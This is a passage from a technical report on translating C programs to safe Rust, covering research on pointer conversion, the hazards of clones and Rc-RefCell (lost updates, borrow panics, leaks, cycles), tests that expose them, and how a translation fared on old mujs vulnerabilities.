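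Emre and colleagues removed those other obstacles artificially. They replaced the expression for "array plus offset" with one that evaluates the offset and returns the array unchanged, and they replaced external functions with stubs that loop forever. The resulting programs no longer work, but the borrow checker still has the same relationships between pointers to check. The experiment measures how many pointers Laertes could convert if ownership and lifetimes were the only remaining problems.

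The test covered 14 C programs with about 119,000 lines. The number of pointer declarations that Laertes could attempt rose from 641 to 8,537. It had converted 464 of the original 641, or 72%, and it converted 987 of the 8,537, or 12%. The paper's text gives the first rate as 93%, which doesn't match its own table.

It would be wrong to conclude that the other 88% share data in ways that Rust forbids. Laertes requires pointers to have the same type if the program assigns one to the other, so a single raw pointer can force many others to stay raw:

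```text
z = y      y could be a safe reference
z = x      x has to be a raw pointer, so z does too, and then y
```

In the terminal program tmux, four raw pointers are enough to keep 85% of the 4,635 pointers raw. The researchers inserted a conversion where a safe reference flows into a raw pointer, so that the reference can stay safe. This raised the share of safe pointers across all the programs from 12% to 21%. Allowing conversions that might break Rust's aliasing rules would have raised it to 24%. Tmux accounts for more than half of all the pointers, and without it the share would have risen from about 13% to 26%.

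Even the improved method left roughly four in five pointers unconverted. That figure reflects the limits of one approach that leaves the program's structure alone, and is not an estimate of how many pointers need an Rc. In two small programs, grabc and xzoom, the conversions did not help at all, because unsafe uses of an effectively global pointer affected the rest of the program. This is another reason to list globals first in an inventory.

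Later tools get further, mostly by allowing more kinds of replacement. &inator can give every pointer in the C code it supports a safe type, since it can always fall back on Rc-RefCell. Chen and colleagues checked its output by hand on six small programs, the largest with 346 lines, and found no better interface for any of them. The method is slow, though, and took about seven hours on a program of 3,656 lines. Dehghan and colleagues' Rustine removes most raw pointers, but its counts do not show how many became references and how many became clones, RefCells or indices. No one yet seems to have directly measured how often C programs share data in a way that rules out plain references.

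### What people and a language model choose

The user study by Li and colleagues gives an idea of how people translate C programs when they are free to restructure them. In April 2024, computer security students with little Rust experience each had 20 days to translate one of eight C programs of 322 to 536 lines into Rust without `unsafe`. They could use any tools. Of the 33 who agreed to take part in the analysis, 31 produced a final translation that compiled.

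When C had several pointers to the same data, the students mostly eliminated the extra ones. In a text formatter, for example, one C pointer marks the start of a line while another moves along it, and Rust string methods can replace the second. Students eliminated extra pointers in 25 of the 31 translations and used cloning in 13. None used reference-counted handles for data on the stack or heap. For globals, only three students relied on run-time borrow checks or locks, while 19 moved the globals into local objects.

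The study counted 1,261 variables that hold or refer to data, including strings and vectors. For 95.6% of the owning variables and 99.7% of the borrowed ones, the compiler alone ensures that the data still exists when the program uses it. Most of the run-time checks that data still exists concern globals. However, 98.4% of the owning variables and 90.9% of the borrowed ones may need a run-time check that an access stays inside the data. An index arena would score very well by these figures, because the array counts as an ordinary owned value and the integers that replace pointers do not count as references.

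The study also reports that 63.1% of accesses to `Option` values, Rust's replacement for pointers that may be null, can panic because they use `unwrap` or something like it. The others handle the empty case. The figure excludes array accesses and RefCell borrows. Panics were avoidable in most cases, since for seven of the eight programs, at least one student's translation had none in randomly generated tests, apart from aborts over text encoding.

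One of the C programs, a URL parser, had a use-after-free bug similar to the one in the session table. It kept a pointer to an input string that could be freed too early. All the students who translated the parser copied the string. Cloning was the right fix because the parser needs the text as it was, whereas a session can end after it is cloned and the clone would not reflect that.

*Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports which types a language model chose to replace raw pointers. Its system, PR2, takes c2rust's output for 28 projects and asks GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, whether each local raw pointer owns its memory, whether it points to one value or an array, and whether the program writes through it. A decision tree then uses the answers to pick one of six types. PR2 rewrites the function and tries up to five times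 to repair it if it fails to compile or breaks a test.

| | User study | PR2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the shares refer to | 1,261 variables in finished translations | Pointers that PR2 managed to replace |
| Owning types | 49.2% | 41.6% |
| Read-only references | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Mutable references | 11.6% | About 17%, by subtraction |
| Rc, RefCell and similar | Rare, mainly for globals | Not among the six types |
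| Indices in place of pointers | Not counted | Not among the six types |

The PR2 column does not add up to 100% because the published categories leave 7.6% unexplained. PR2's figures are weak evidence about shared pointers, even though the two columns look similar. On average, PR2 replaced only 18.57% of a project's local raw pointers, and it could not replace a pointer that needed an Rc. None of its three questions is about whether anything else holds the same pointer, and the prompt has the model look for aliases only after choosing the type.

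The user study is better evidence that people can often avoid run-time sharing, although its programs are short and mostly process text, so they have few structures like a session table. Li and colleagues also looked at six programs from uutils, a mature Rust rewrite of the GNU command-line tools. They checked about 20 places where the C code has aliasing pointers and found a clear counterpart for only four, all of them elisions. An Rc-RefCell around ordinary data in a translated command-line tool is therefore probably there out of habit. In a tree, or in a server that keeps sessions open, the reader has to check the inventory to tell whether it is needed.

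## Testing clones for lost updates and outdated copies

A clone turns one C object into two Rust values. If one changes while the program still uses the other, the program can read an outdated copy or lose an update that it made only to the copy. The compiler reports neither problem, and searching for `clone` doesn't find every copy because some happen without a call.

### What Rust copies, and when

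```rust
let a = record.clone();   // Session: a second record
let b = handle.clone();   // Rc: another handle to the same record
let c = bytes;            // [u8; 4]: a second array
let d = list;             // Vec: a move, so list is now unusable
```

Only `a` and `c` can get out of step with their originals. A reviewer who counts the word "clone" finds `a` and `b`.

For the second line, Brown University's *Rc&lt;T&gt;, the Reference Counted Smart Pointer* recommends the same `Rc::clone` form as Clippy. The Rust Project's *Ergonomic ref-counting*, a development goal for 2026, points out that `map.clone()` could mean a second handle or a full copy. Rust's developers want the language itself to show the difference and have proposed a method called `share`, which so far exists only in Rust's experimental "nightly" version. According to the Rust Project's *Trait Share*, it works on `Rc`, shared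 references and a few similar types, but not on `Vec`, `String` or `Box`. Calling `record.share()` on a plain session would therefore fail to compile.

A single clone can also be partly separate and partly shared. As Educated Guesswork's *Understanding Memory Management, Part 4* explains, a derived `clone` clones each field in turn. If one field is an Rc, the new struct gets another handle to the same data:

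```rust
#[derive(Clone)]
struct Session { user: String, is_admin: Rc<Cell<bool>> }
```

Taking away admin rights would affect every clone of this session, but changing the user name would affect only one.

The third line of the first example copies silently because integer arrays have the `Copy` trait, which makes Rust duplicate a value on assignment instead of moving it. A struct can have this trait too if all its fields do. The report's `Session` contains a `String` and can't, but a more literal translation of the C struct could:

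```rust
#[derive(Clone, Copy)]
struct Session { user: [u8; 32], is_admin: bool }

let current = sessions[0];    // compiles, and copies the record
```

The last line is the model's first draft from the repair loop, where the compiler rejected it. Here it compiles without an error or a call to `clone`. Translators have a good reason to add `Copy`, since C programs often pass small structs by value. Scylla, the rule-based translator, adds it to every struct that allows it. Clippy can make these copies harder to find, because its default lint `clone_on_copy` recommends deleting `.clone()` on such types, which leaves the copy in place. Removing `Copy` from the struct and recompiling reveals most of these copies as errors about moved values.

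### The session table after a demotion

The session program never changes `is_admin` after login, so the only thing its clone could miss was a logout. Suppose it gains a function that takes away admin rights:

```c
void demote(const char *user) {
    for (struct session *s = sessions; s; s = s->next)
        if (strcmp(s->user, user) == 0)
            s->is_admin = 0;
}
```

Bo logs in as an administrator and becomes current. While the program is serving Bo's request, someone demotes Bo.

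```rust
let mut sessions = vec![session("bo", true)];
let current = sessions[0].clone();
sessions[0].is_admin = false;            // Bo is no longer an admin
println!("{}", current.is_admin);        // true
```

Bo still gets the admin page. If the code used `&sessions[0]` instead of the clone, it would not compile, because the third line changes a vector that `current` has borrowed. The clone removed that error, which was the only sign that two names had referred to the same record.

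The reverse happens if the program writes to the copy. Suppose Bo gives up admin rights for the rest of the session. The C code does this with `current->is_admin = 0`.

```rust
let sessions = vec![session("bo", true)];
let mut current = sessions[0].clone();
current.is_admin = false;                // Bo gives up admin rights
println!("{}", sessions[0].is_admin);    // true
```

The next request that looks Bo up in the table has admin rights again.

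The C program has neither fault. `current` and the list hold the same address, so the session has only one `is_admin` field, and a write through either pointer changes it. A C programmer would have to copy the struct explicitly to get a second record, for example with `struct session copy = *current;`.

User complaints are unlikely to expose the outdated copy, because people rarely report having too many rights. If someone had promoted Bo instead, the program would have refused Bo the admin page, and Bo would probably have reported it.

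### Scylla and the copied array

*Scylla* describes a version of this problem in which the C code contains no struct and the Rust code no `clone`. The code below is a variant of the paper's example. In C, the name of an array turns into a pointer to its first element when the program assigns it:

```c
uint8_t key[4] = {0};
uint8_t *k = key;
k[0] = 1;                 // key[0] is now 1
```

Scylla normally translates a pointer like `k` into a borrow, which shares the array as C does. But some pointers have to own their memory, and Scylla gives those the type `Box`, Rust's owning pointer to the heap. If the C program assigns a local array to one of them, the array has to go into a box:

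```rust
let key = [0u8; 4];
let mut k: Box<[u8]> = Box::new(key);
k[0] = 1;                 // key[0] is still 0
```

`key` is an integer array, which has the `Copy` trait, so Rust copies it into the box and leaves `key` usable with its old contents. Rust has no way to disable this copying for such arrays. If `key` were a `Vec`, Rust would move it, and any later use of `key` would be an error.

Scylla's developers, Aymeric Fromherz and Jonathan Protzenko, therefore added their own rule. While translating, the tool keeps a list of the variables that the program may use at each point. When it puts an array into a box, it deletes the array's name from the list. If the C code uses that name again, the translation stops with an error instead of producing a program that could silently give wrong results, and the programmer has to change the C source. The rule is stricter than necessary, since it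 also rejects programs that only read the old array and never change either copy.

The Rust compiler has no such rule, so code translated by a language model or a person lacks this protection. A reviewer can get much the same effect by wrapping the array in a struct without `Copy`, such as `struct Key([u8; 4]);`. Assigning a `Key` then moves it, and the compiler reports any later use of the old name.

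Fromherz and Protzenko prefer to remove the sharing before translation. In the compression library bzip2, one large struct held several pointers to the same data. They replaced the extra pointers with macros that compute the position at each use, then ran bzip2's test suite on the C code to check that it still worked. All their edits changed 3.5% of the source in the files for compression.

### Tests that expose the faults

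For each object that has several holders in the pointer inventory, the tester writes a new value through one name, reads it through all the others, and then repeats this with each of the other names as the writer. Two names give two writer-reader pairs, and three names give six. If a program is too large to inventory by hand, the tester could take the names from the aliasing that Shetty and colleagues record while the C program runs.

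```rust
#[test]
fn demotion_reaches_current() {
    let mut sessions = vec![session("bo", true)];
    let current = sessions[0].clone();
    sessions[0].is_admin = false;
    assert!(!current.is_admin);          // fails
}
```

In a full translation, the test should call the program's own functions, since any of them may contain the clone. It must write a value that differs from the old one, after the program makes the clone and before it makes a fresh one. If a server clones the session at the start of every request, a test that demotes Bo between two requests will pass because the second request gets a fresh clone.

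Comparing the state with the C program after each step finds faults that a comparison of final results misses. Here is whether Bo is an administrator, first according to the table and then according to `current`:

| Step | C program | Clone version |
|---|---|---|
| Bo logs in and becomes current | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Someone demotes Bo | no / no | no / **yes** |
| Someone restores Bo's rights | yes / yes | yes / yes |

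The two programs match again at the end. The comparison has to stop when Bo logs out, because reading `current` in C is undefined behaviour from then on.

*RustAssure* (2025) automates part of this. It runs a C function and its translation on symbolic inputs, which stand for many possible values at once, and compares the results. In a translation of code from the libcsv library, it found that the Rust function set the field `blk_size` only if its previous value was not zero. Cloning didn't cause that bug, but a lost update also leaves a field with the wrong value. Comparing single functions would probably miss Bo's demotion, though, because `demote` and the code that serves the page are each correct when tested alone.

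High line coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will catch these bugs either. One test that demotes Bo and another that serves Bo can together execute every line without either test doing both. In the user study by Li and colleagues, 26 of the 31 student translations passed tests that covered at least 85% of the C program's lines. Nearly all of the 31 still behaved differently from the C code on some inputs, and random testing found the differences easily. The study doesn't attribute these differences to clones. For a session table, random sequences of logins, demotions, promotions and logouts would be an easy test to add.

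The reviewer should also check that the program either never writes to a clone or writes the changes back. Removing `mut` from the clone's declaration and compiling shows the writes, since each one becomes an error. This check finds only lost updates. It misses Bo's outdated `current` because the program never writes to that copy.

To find outdated copies, the reviewer can temporarily replace the clone with a borrow. If the program compiles, it didn't need the clone. If compilation fails, the error points to a line that may change the original while the copy is still in use. In the session table, that line is the demotion. Some of these errors are false alarms, such as the one a new login would cause even though it doesn't change Bo's record.

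Writing back has a trap of its own:

```rust
let mut current = sessions[0].clone();
sessions[0].is_admin = false;            // someone demotes Bo
current.user = "robert".to_string();     // Bo changes the user name
sessions[0] = current;                   // Bo is an admin again
```

The last line overwrites the whole record with the copy, which has the new name but was made before the demotion, so the demotion is lost. In C, both changes would survive. Writing back only the changed field avoids this. To catch the bug, a test has to change two different fields, one in the copy and one in the original, before the program writes the copy back.

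### When a clone is harmless

A clone is harmless if neither it nor the original changes while the program still uses both. If one changes, the clone is harmless only if the program needs the other to keep the old value, or copies the change across before anything reads the other.

Data that never changes satisfies this rule, whatever its size, and so does a copy that replaces the original. In one translation from the user study, a text formatter reads characters from the original line, writes them to a new string with tabs turned into spaces, and then uses only the new string. If later code printed the original line, the output would contain tabs again.

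Cryptographic code has many small copies of this kind. For the key-exchange program FrodoKEM, Fromherz and Protzenko changed 5.5% of 1,451 lines of C, and 17% of those changes copied small arrays that the code passes to functions. In an implementation of the elliptic curve P256, the C multiplication function may receive the same array as input and as output. They split it into two versions, one for separate arrays and one that makes a copy first. In Rust, the second looks roughly like this:

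```rust
fn fmul_in_place(dst: &mut [u32; 8], b: &[u32; 8]) {
    let a = *dst;             // a silent copy
    fmul(dst, &a, b);         // reads a, writes dst
}
```

The copy goes out of date as soon as `fmul` writes its result, but the multiplication needs the old input, which the copy still holds. The result goes into the caller's array, and the copy disappears when the function returns.

Sometimes a program clones a value specifically to keep the copy separate from the original. *The promise of Rust*, on fasterthanli.me, describes passing a clone to a function so that the function can't modify the original. A snapshot such as an audit log entry also needs this separation, and its tests should fail if a later write to the original changes the snapshot.

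A clone also removes the dangling pointer, because the copy owns its memory and nothing else can free it. The students fixed the URL parser this way, and clones also removed known bugs in the JavaScript interpreter mujs. Few repairs are simpler for a small record that never changes.

General advice on clones tends to focus on unnecessary copying rather than lost updates. rust-unofficial, a community project that catalogues Rust design patterns, lists cloning to satisfy the borrow checker as an anti-pattern and warns that the clone and the original don't stay synchronised. But its exceptions, such as prototypes and code where readability matters more than speed, are only reasons to accept inefficiency. The rubric of Okhravi and colleagues allows an occasional clone where a borrow would have worked. That clone is probably harmless, because if the borrow compiles, nothing changes the original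 in the meantime. This reasoning doesn't cover the clone in the session table, which a borrow can't replace.

With `demote` in the program, that clone is correct only if a request should keep the rights it started with, even after a demotion or logout. If that is intended, renaming `current` to something like `session_at_start` would make it clear. Otherwise the clone is a bug, and the test above should stay in the suite until someone fixes the bug.

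## Testing Rc-RefCell code for panics, leaks and objects kept alive

With Rc-RefCell, `current` and the session list point to the same record, so neither can hold an outdated copy after Bo's demotion. But counters now check when the program may change a record and how long the record lasts, and they do this at run time instead of at compile time. The program can panic if it uses the handles in the wrong order, and if it keeps one too long, the record stays in memory after its session has ended.

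### What Rc and RefCell count

`Rc::new` puts a value on the heap next to two counters. In Rust's *rc.rs*, the standard library's source file for the type, the layout is essentially this:

```rust
struct RcInner<T> {
    strong: Cell<usize>,
    weak: Cell<usize>,
    value: T,
}
```

The strong count is the number of `Rc` handles to a value. `Rc::clone` adds one and dropping a handle subtracts one. When the count reaches zero, Rust drops the value. `Rc::downgrade` creates a `Weak` handle, which adds to the weak count instead. A `Weak` handle keeps the block of memory allocated but doesn't keep the value in it alive. To use the value, the program has to call `upgrade`, which returns a new `Rc` if the value still exists and `None` if it doesn't.

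RefCell adds a counter for borrows. In Rust's *cell.rs* it is a signed integer, and each call first looks at its value:

| Counter | Meaning | `borrow()` | `borrow_mut()` | `try_borrow_mut()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody uses the value | Succeeds, counter becomes 1 | Succeeds, counter becomes −1 | Same as `borrow_mut()` |
| Above 0 | That many readers | Succeeds, counter rises by 1 | Panics | Returns an error |
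| Below 0 | A writer | Panics | Panics | Returns an error |

`borrow_mut` calls `try_borrow_mut` and panics if it gets an error. A successful call returns a guard, a value that gives access to the record and resets the counter when the program drops the guard. The borrow therefore lasts until the guard goes out of scope, whereas an ordinary Rust borrow ends at its last use.

```rust
let mut s = current.borrow_mut();
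s.is_admin = false;                          // last use of s
println!("{}", current.borrow().is_admin);   // panic
```

The same sequence would compile and run with an ordinary `&mut` reference in place of the guard. But the guard `s` still exists on the third line, so the counter is −1. Adding `drop(s)` before that line fixes it. The comments in *cell.rs* call a forgotten guard "the major hazard" of RefCell.

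Searching the code for `borrow` doesn't find every place that can panic. According to Rust's reference page *RefCell*, the methods `replace`, `swap`, `take` and `clone`, and comparisons with `==` or `<`, also panic if they conflict with an existing borrow. `swap` also panics if both arguments are the same cell, although swapping a value with itself would be harmless in C.

RefCell checks borrows in both debug and release builds, so a conflict that panics in testing also panics in a release build. By default, however, integer overflow panics in a debug build but silently wraps around in a release build.

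### A callback that logs out the session it is visiting

Suppose the session program has a new function that calls another function for every session, and the program uses it to log out everyone who isn't an administrator.

```c
void for_each(void (*visit)(struct session *)) {
    struct session *s = sessions;
    while (s) {
        struct session *next = s->next;
        visit(s);
        s = next;
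    }
}

void expire(struct session *s) {
    if (!s->is_admin) logout(s->user);
}
```

This C code is correct. `for_each` reads the `next` pointer before it calls `visit`, so the callback may free the session it receives. In the Rust version, the list needs its own RefCell because both the loop and the callback have to access it.

```rust
type Shared = Rc<RefCell<Session>>;
type Table = RefCell<Vec<Shared>>;

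fn logout(table: &Table, user: &str) {
    table.borrow_mut().retain(|s| s.borrow().user != user);
}

fn for_each(table: &Table, visit: impl Fn(&Shared)) {
    for s in table.borrow().iter() {
        visit(s);
    }
}

for_each(&table, |s| {
    if !s.borrow().is_admin {
        logout(&table, &s.borrow().user);    // panic inside logout
    }
});
```

The guard from `table.borrow()` in the loop header lasts until the loop ends. When the loop reaches Ann, the callback calls `logout`, which calls `table.borrow_mut()`. The table's borrow counter is still 1, so the program panics with the message "RefCell already borrowed". If everyone in the table is an administrator, the callback never calls `logout` and the program doesn't panic.

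Copying the handles into a second vector before the loop would remove the panic, because the table's guard could then end early. But if the callback logs out some other session, the copy still contains it and the loop visits it later. The panic would have become a logical use-after-free. Weak handles avoid this:

```rust
fn for_each(table: &Table, visit: impl Fn(&Shared)) {
    let snapshot: Vec<_> =
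        table.borrow().iter().map(Rc::downgrade).collect();
    for weak in snapshot {
        if let Some(s) = weak.upgrade() { visit(&s); }
    }
}
```

The guard is now dropped at the end of the first statement. The loop skips sessions removed in the meantime, provided that only the table was keeping them alive.

A conflict can also depend on the data alone. This line copies one session's rights to another:

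```rust
a.borrow_mut().is_admin = b.borrow().is_admin;
```

The C statement `a->is_admin = b->is_admin` works when `a` and `b` are the same session, but the Rust version, `a.borrow_mut().is_admin = b.borrow().is_admin;`, panics. Rust evaluates the right-hand side first, and the guard from `b.borrow()` lasts until the semicolon, so it is still held when `a.borrow_mut()` runs. Reading the value into a variable in a separate statement first prevents the panic.

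Chen and colleagues' tool &inator avoids this conflict because it treats such an assignment as a read followed by a write. Translations that use its types can still panic on a borrow. Chen and colleagues are most concerned about function signatures that contain a guard type. A function could receive a write guard for a session and then need to borrow the same session. The tool could avoid using guards in signatures, but they leave open how common the problem is and how best to solve it.

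### Why tests miss these panics

`logout` and `for_each` both work when tests call them separately, because each test starts with the counter at zero. The panic occurs only when one runs inside the other. This re-entry often happens through callbacks, recursion or destructors.

*Already borrowed error?*, a question on the Rust users' forum, describes a function that removes a tree node together with its children. The function takes a write guard on the node, calls itself for each child, and then drops the guard. Each child needs a write guard on its parent to remove itself from the parent's list, but the outer call still holds one, so removing a node with even one child panics. Removing a leaf works as long as nothing else has borrowed the parent. A test on a leaf would therefore miss this panic, even though it would execute every line of the function except the recursive call.

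*PanicFI* (Ni, Feng and colleagues, 2024) collected 102 real panic bugs and their fixes from the 500 most downloaded Rust libraries. The affected projects had an average test coverage of about 77%. Ni and colleagues suggest that unit tests often miss panics because developers write the tests to check a function's logic.

They also catalogued the causes of panics, using the source code of the compiler and standard library. The ten categories include `unwrap` on an empty value, arithmetic overflow, an index out of bounds and "mixed borrowing", their name for a RefCell conflict. Their example of a fix for mixed borrowing comes from Stack Overflow, while their examples of the other published fixes come from real projects. This may mean popular libraries rarely have this bug, but it is weak evidence about translated C, which may use RefCell much more.

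The fix is to delete the second borrow. In the session program that would mean deleting the borrow in `logout`, and with it the removal of the session. The panic would be gone, but nobody could log out. Ni and colleagues' repair tool runs the project's existing tests on each patch, so it would notice only if a test checked that the session had gone. A good test for re-entry therefore checks the result as well:

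```rust
#[test]
fn callback_can_log_out_visited_session() {
    let table = RefCell::new(vec![
        Rc::new(RefCell::new(session("ann", false))),
    ]);
    for_each(&table, |s| logout(&table, &s.borrow().user));
    assert!(table.borrow().is_empty());
}
```

The tester can write one such test for every operation that a callback might perform. For the session table, these operations include logging out another session, logging someone in, demoting the visited session and starting a second `for_each`. When a function takes two arguments of the same type, a test should also pass the same object for both.

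The panic message gives the line of the borrow that failed, which here is the correct line in `logout`. The line in the panic message was the faulty statement in only 40 of the 102 bugs in Ni and colleagues' collection. The Rust standard library's optional `debug_refcell` feature adds the location of the earliest borrow still active to the message. The `RefCell` replacement in Docs.rs' *dioxus-debug-cell 0.1.1* lists the locations of all active borrows in debug builds.

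A reviewer can also look for guards that stay alive while the program calls other code. The safest style is to take a guard, copy out what the next step needs, and drop the guard before calling anything else. Small fields such as `is_admin` can go in a `Cell`, which needs no guard.

In principle, a tool could prove that borrows never conflict. *Reasoning about Interior Mutability in Rust using Library-Defined Capabilities* (Poli, Denis and colleagues, 2024) describes Mendel, a verifier that proves that programs using types such as Rc and RefCell don't panic. It relies on annotations that describe what each type guarantees. For example, while a program holds a read guard on a cell, a call to an unknown function can't change the cell's value. If the program also holds a write guard, Mendel can conclude that that guard belongs to a different cell.

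On a 71-line RefCell test program, Mendel took 13.5 seconds and gave the expected result, either a proof or an error report, for all 25 assertions. Some of the program's functions have the precondition that their RefCell argument is not already borrowed. If `logout` had the same precondition, a verifier of this kind should reject the call from inside the original `for_each`, where the loop's guard is still alive. But Mendel can't check the session program as written because it doesn't support closures, loops or iterators. Poli and colleagues say that adding them would take engineering work but no change to the method.

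### Sessions that outlive their logout

Bo's record has a strong count of 2 once `current` refers to it. Logout only lowers the count to 1, so the record survives with its admin rights.

Those rights can no longer change through the table, because `demote` searches the list and Bo's record is no longer in it. The Rc-RefCell version handled a demotion correctly while Bo was logged in, and the clone version did not, but after logout both versions have the same fault.

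A Weak handle makes a useful probe for this, since it can observe the record without keeping it alive:

```rust
#[test]
fn logout_frees_the_session() {
    let mut sessions = vec![Rc::new(RefCell::new(session("bo", true)))];
    let current = Rc::clone(&sessions[0]);
    let probe = Rc::downgrade(&sessions[0]);
    sessions.retain(|s| s.borrow().user != "bo");
    assert!(probe.upgrade().is_none());      // fails
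    drop(current);
}
```

The final `drop` only shows that `current` exists until that point. In a full translation, the probe should go in the program's own login and logout code, because any struct may have stored a handle.

If a session should end at logout, the repair is to make `current` itself a Weak:

```rust
let current = Rc::downgrade(&sessions[0]);
sessions.retain(|s| s.borrow().user != "bo");
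match current.upgrade() {
    Some(s) => println!("{}", s.borrow().is_admin),
    None => println!("session ended"),
}
```

This prints "session ended". It is the first version of the session program that detects and reports the logout. The type also requires any later code that uses `current` to handle this case, although a hurried translator can still write `upgrade().unwrap()`, which panics after the logout.

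`Weak` works only if the list holds the only lasting `Rc`. Each `upgrade` creates another `Rc`, so a request that upgrades at the start and then waits for the network keeps the session alive while it waits. The program should upgrade just before it needs the record and drop that `Rc` soon afterwards. It should also eventually drop old `Weak` handles, since each one keeps the record's memory allocated even after the value is gone.

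### Cycles and long chains

Reference counting also fails if two records hold handles to each other. Suppose Bo can open a support session as Ann, and the program has to reach each of the two sessions from the other.

```rust
struct Session {
    user: String,
    parent: Option<Rc<RefCell<Session>>>,
    child: Option<Rc<RefCell<Session>>>,
}

let bo = Rc::new(RefCell::new(Session {
    user: "bo".into(), parent: None, child: None }));
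let ann = Rc::new(RefCell::new(Session {
    user: "ann".into(), parent: Some(Rc::clone(&bo)), child: None }));
bo.borrow_mut().child = Some(Rc::clone(&ann));
```

Both records now have a strong count of 2. When the variables `bo` and `ann` go out of scope, both counts fall to 1 and stay there, so the program never frees the records even though it can no longer reach them. A C program would have called `free` on each record, regardless of the pointers between them. A translation that replaces `free(bo)` with `drop(bo)`, or leaves it out because Rust frees memory automatically, leaks the record.

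Making the upward link Weak solves the problem:

```rust
parent: Option<Weak<RefCell<Session>>>,
```

Now `bo` is the only strong handle to Bo's record. Once the program has dropped both variables, Bo's count reaches zero, and Rust drops his record, its `child` handle and then Ann's record. *rc.rs* recommends the same arrangement for trees, with strong handles from parents to children and Weak handles back. Because the strong handle here runs from Bo to Ann, Ann's session ends with Bo's unless something else holds a strong handle to her record. If her session should continue after his, the session table has to own both records, and both links can be Weak.

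The test is the logout test with a probe on each record. For a server, the tester should also repeat the whole login and logout sequence many thousands of times and watch memory use, since a single leaked pair is too small to notice.

Creating a cycle normally requires changing a record after other handles to it exist, which an `Rc` alone doesn't allow. Removing unnecessary RefCells therefore prevents most accidental cycles as well as borrow panics. Some C structures, however, are hard to translate without cycles. Chen and colleagues warn that an interface chosen by &inator may force any safe implementation to create Rc cycles, and therefore leak, even if the original C program freed everything.

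A chain of handles without a cycle can fail in the opposite way, at the moment when Rust does free it. The `Vec` in the session table has no chain, but a more literal translation could keep C's linked list:

```rust
struct Session { user: String, next: Option<Rc<RefCell<Session>>> }
```

Dropping the first record drops its `next` handle. If that was the last handle to the second record, Rust drops the second record before it finishes dropping the first, and so on down the list. *rc.rs* releases each record's memory only after dropping the record's contents, so every record in the chain needs its own stack space until the last one has been dropped. A C program would usually free the list in a loop, which uses the same small amount of stack however long the list is.

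If the stack runs out, Rust aborts the whole process. This isn't a panic, and the program can't catch it. Weak doesn't help either, because something has to keep the next record alive. The repair is to take the list apart in a loop:

```rust
let mut next = head.take();
while let Some(s) = next {
    next = Rc::into_inner(s).and_then(|cell| cell.into_inner().next);
}
```

`Rc::into_inner` returns the value only if `s` is its last handle. The loop therefore stops at a record that something else still uses and leaves the rest of the list attached to it. A test that builds and drops a list of a million records should show whether a translation overflows the stack. It should run on a thread with the same stack size as in production, because new Rust threads usually get less stack than the main one.

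### When a panic is better than the C behaviour

Anyone who can trigger a panic from outside can use it to take the service down. An `Rc` can't move between threads, so the whole session table belongs to one thread. If a panic ends that thread, everyone loses their session.

The usual reply is that a controlled stop is better than memory corruption, which is convincing for the original bug. A panic on Ann's request would have made the program refuse one page or, at worst, stop. The C program probably grants admin rights instead, and a use-after-free in other programs can let an attacker run code.

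The argument that a panic is safer than undefined behaviour doesn't apply to `for_each`, because the C version is correct and the translation introduced the panic. Before accepting a panic as the safer outcome, a reviewer should check whether the C program had undefined behaviour on the same input. If it didn't, the panic is a translation error.

A server can limit the damage by catching panics with `catch_unwind` and failing only the current request. Unwinding the stack drops the guards and restores the borrow counters, but it doesn't undo a half-finished change to the data. Rust marks a `Mutex` as "poisoned" if a thread panics while holding the lock, but `RefCell` has no similar mechanism. The compiler does reject code inside `catch_unwind` that uses a reference to a `RefCell`, unless the programmer explicitly confirms that this is acceptable. `catch_unwind` can't catch panics if the program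 is set to abort on every panic.

### Twenty old vulnerabilities in a JavaScript interpreter

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, tested what happens to known security bugs in a translation. Their system, Reboot, uses AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It first strips an interpreter down to a version that does little more than print a string, translates that to Rust, and then restores the features step by step. Tests and a code review by other agents follow each step. The resulting Rust must not contain any `unsafe` code.

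One of the programs was mujs, a JavaScript interpreter with about 17,000 lines of C and 30 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) in its history. Wang and colleagues put 20 of them back into the latest version. The other ten no longer applied or conflicted with later ones. Reboot translated this version into Rust, and the researchers ran the original exploit for each vulnerability on the C program and on debug and release builds of the Rust program. They also compared the vulnerable C code with its translation by hand.

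| Error in C | Cases | Eliminated | Mitigated | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap use-after-free | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Other buffer overflow or out-of-bounds read | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Null pointer dereference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integer overflow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty bytecode | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack exhaustion | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **14** | **4** | **2** |

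"Mitigated" means that the memory corruption is gone but the program can still fail in some other way. Two of the heap overflows became stack exhaustion, and another became an abort because the program tried to allocate far too much memory. In the mitigated integer overflow, the debug build panics. The release build wraps the number and continues, but bounds checks keep the wrong number from corrupting memory. The two remaining cases involve recursion without a depth limit, which Rust doesn't prevent.

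The use-after-free bugs are the closest to the one in the session table:

| Vulnerability | What went wrong in C | What the Rust version does | Exploit on the Rust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-44789 | A setter in the script frees a property while the interpreter still holds a pointer to it | Works on a clone of the property | Runs without an error |
| CVE-2021-33796 | The garbage collector frees a regular expression whose text is still in use | Clones the text | Runs without an error |
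| CVE-2020-24343 | The garbage collector marks an object twice, which damages its list and frees memory too early | Has no such collector and uses Rc-RefCell instead | Ends in an unrelated JavaScript exception |

The setter in the first case is a callback that deletes the object its caller is visiting, as in `for_each`. A translation that held a guard on the JavaScript object while calling the setter could have panicked. Cloning the property lets the interpreter release its guard before the call. But the clone still describes the property after the setter has deleted it, which raises the same question as the session table. Only a test of the script's result can show whether the interpreter then does what JavaScript requires. The clone in the second case is easier to trust, since a regular expression's text doesn't normally change.

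Replacing the garbage collector with reference counting removed a class of bugs in the collector, but reference counting can't free cycles, which the old collector could. Wang and colleagues call this a standard trade-off where leaks are acceptable. Leaks may not be acceptable in an interpreter that runs for weeks inside another program. In JavaScript, an ordinary function and its prototype object refer to each other. If the translation stores both links as `Rc`, a script could use up the memory by creating functions in a loop.

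Rc-RefCell was the main reason for the fix in only one of the 18 eliminated or mitigated cases, and clones in two. The researchers attribute four more mainly to other changes in the program's structure, such as replacing a walk through parent pointers with a stack of labels. Rust's types, bounds checks and library functions account for most of the rest.

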